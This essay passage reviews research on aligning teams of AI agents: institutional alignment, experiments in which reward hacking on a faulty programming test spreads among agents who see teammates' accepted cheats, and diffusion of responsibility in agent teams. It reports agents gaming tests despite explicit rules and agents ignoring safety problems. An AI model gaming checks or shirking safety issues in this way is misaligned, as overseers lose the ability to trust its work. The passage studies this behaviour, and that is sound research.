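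Evans and colleagues propose what they call institutional alignment. They compare training on human ratings to a parent correcting a child, and doubt that such training can work for billions of agents. Human societies also rely on institutions with defined roles. A courtroom works because everyone knows what a judge, a lawyer and a jury are supposed to do, whoever fills those roles. Similarly, AI systems with different values could check one another. A labour department's AI might audit a company's hiring program for discrimination, and a court's AI might examine the risk assessments of another branch of government.

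The essay does not test this idea, and the courtroom is a less reassuring example than it seems. Judges can't rely on written procedure alone to recognize when a witness is being evasive or a penalty is excessive, so courts depend on people who already have that understanding. Roles can therefore add to the alignment of individual agents but can't replace it.

### Cheating spreads

Two studies from November 2026 tested how groups of agents behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, by Sumer Vaid, describes 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means getting a high score by exploiting a fault in the scoring. The agents received programming problems in which one test was faulty. They could act honestly, by submitting correct code that failed the test or by reporting the fault, or they could cheat by writing code to pass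 the faulty test, which the instructions forbade.

When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid also put agents in teams of 4 or 16 and gave them a file showing what each teammate had submitted in the previous round and whether it had been accepted. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% cheated. Vaid traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions rather than to being in a team. The sentence stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted, and didn't mention cheating. When single agents received that sentence and an empty file, 30 of 68 (44%) cheated despite an explicit rule against it.

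Agents cheated much more once the file contained examples of teammates cheating. Of the agents that rarely cheated alone, 94% cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat accepted. Marking the cheat as rejected did little to prevent this, perhaps because the file still showed how to do it. The habit also carried over to new tasks. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

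These agents had learned a group's practice from examples and followed it instead of the written rule. That resembles a simple form of socialisation, and it made them behave worse. This is a problem for sceptics who expect social learning to make machines safe.

### Somebody else's job

Srinivasan and Matthews (2026), in *Aligning AI Teams*, studied why agents that behave safely alone may stop doing so in a team. On software and consulting tasks, they found that much of the difference came from diffusion of responsibility, the tendency to leave a problem for someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to look for safety problems affecting the whole project. When a problem came up, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as another agent's job.

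Extra members may not make up for this. Suppose a single agent checks for a danger 90% of the time, but each member of a team of five checks only 30% of the time. If they decide independently, there is an 83% chance (1 − 0.7^5) that at least one checks. If they are copies that all make the same decision, the chance is only 30%.

More capable models did not consistently do better or worse. Anthropic's Mythos Preview had the largest difference between single agents and teams on one task and the smallest on another. Having agents criticise one another's work or talk in a group chat did not reliably help.

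Making one agent responsible for the safety of the whole project did work, and so did having a coordinating agent publish a document of safety requirements. The safety lead gives some support to Evans and colleagues, who recommend defined roles of this kind. The document shows that written rules can still help a great deal when the problem is that no agent treats an issue as its own. But Srinivasan and Matthews judged success by whether a team returned to the behaviour of a single agent, so neither measure corrects a fault that the single agent already has.
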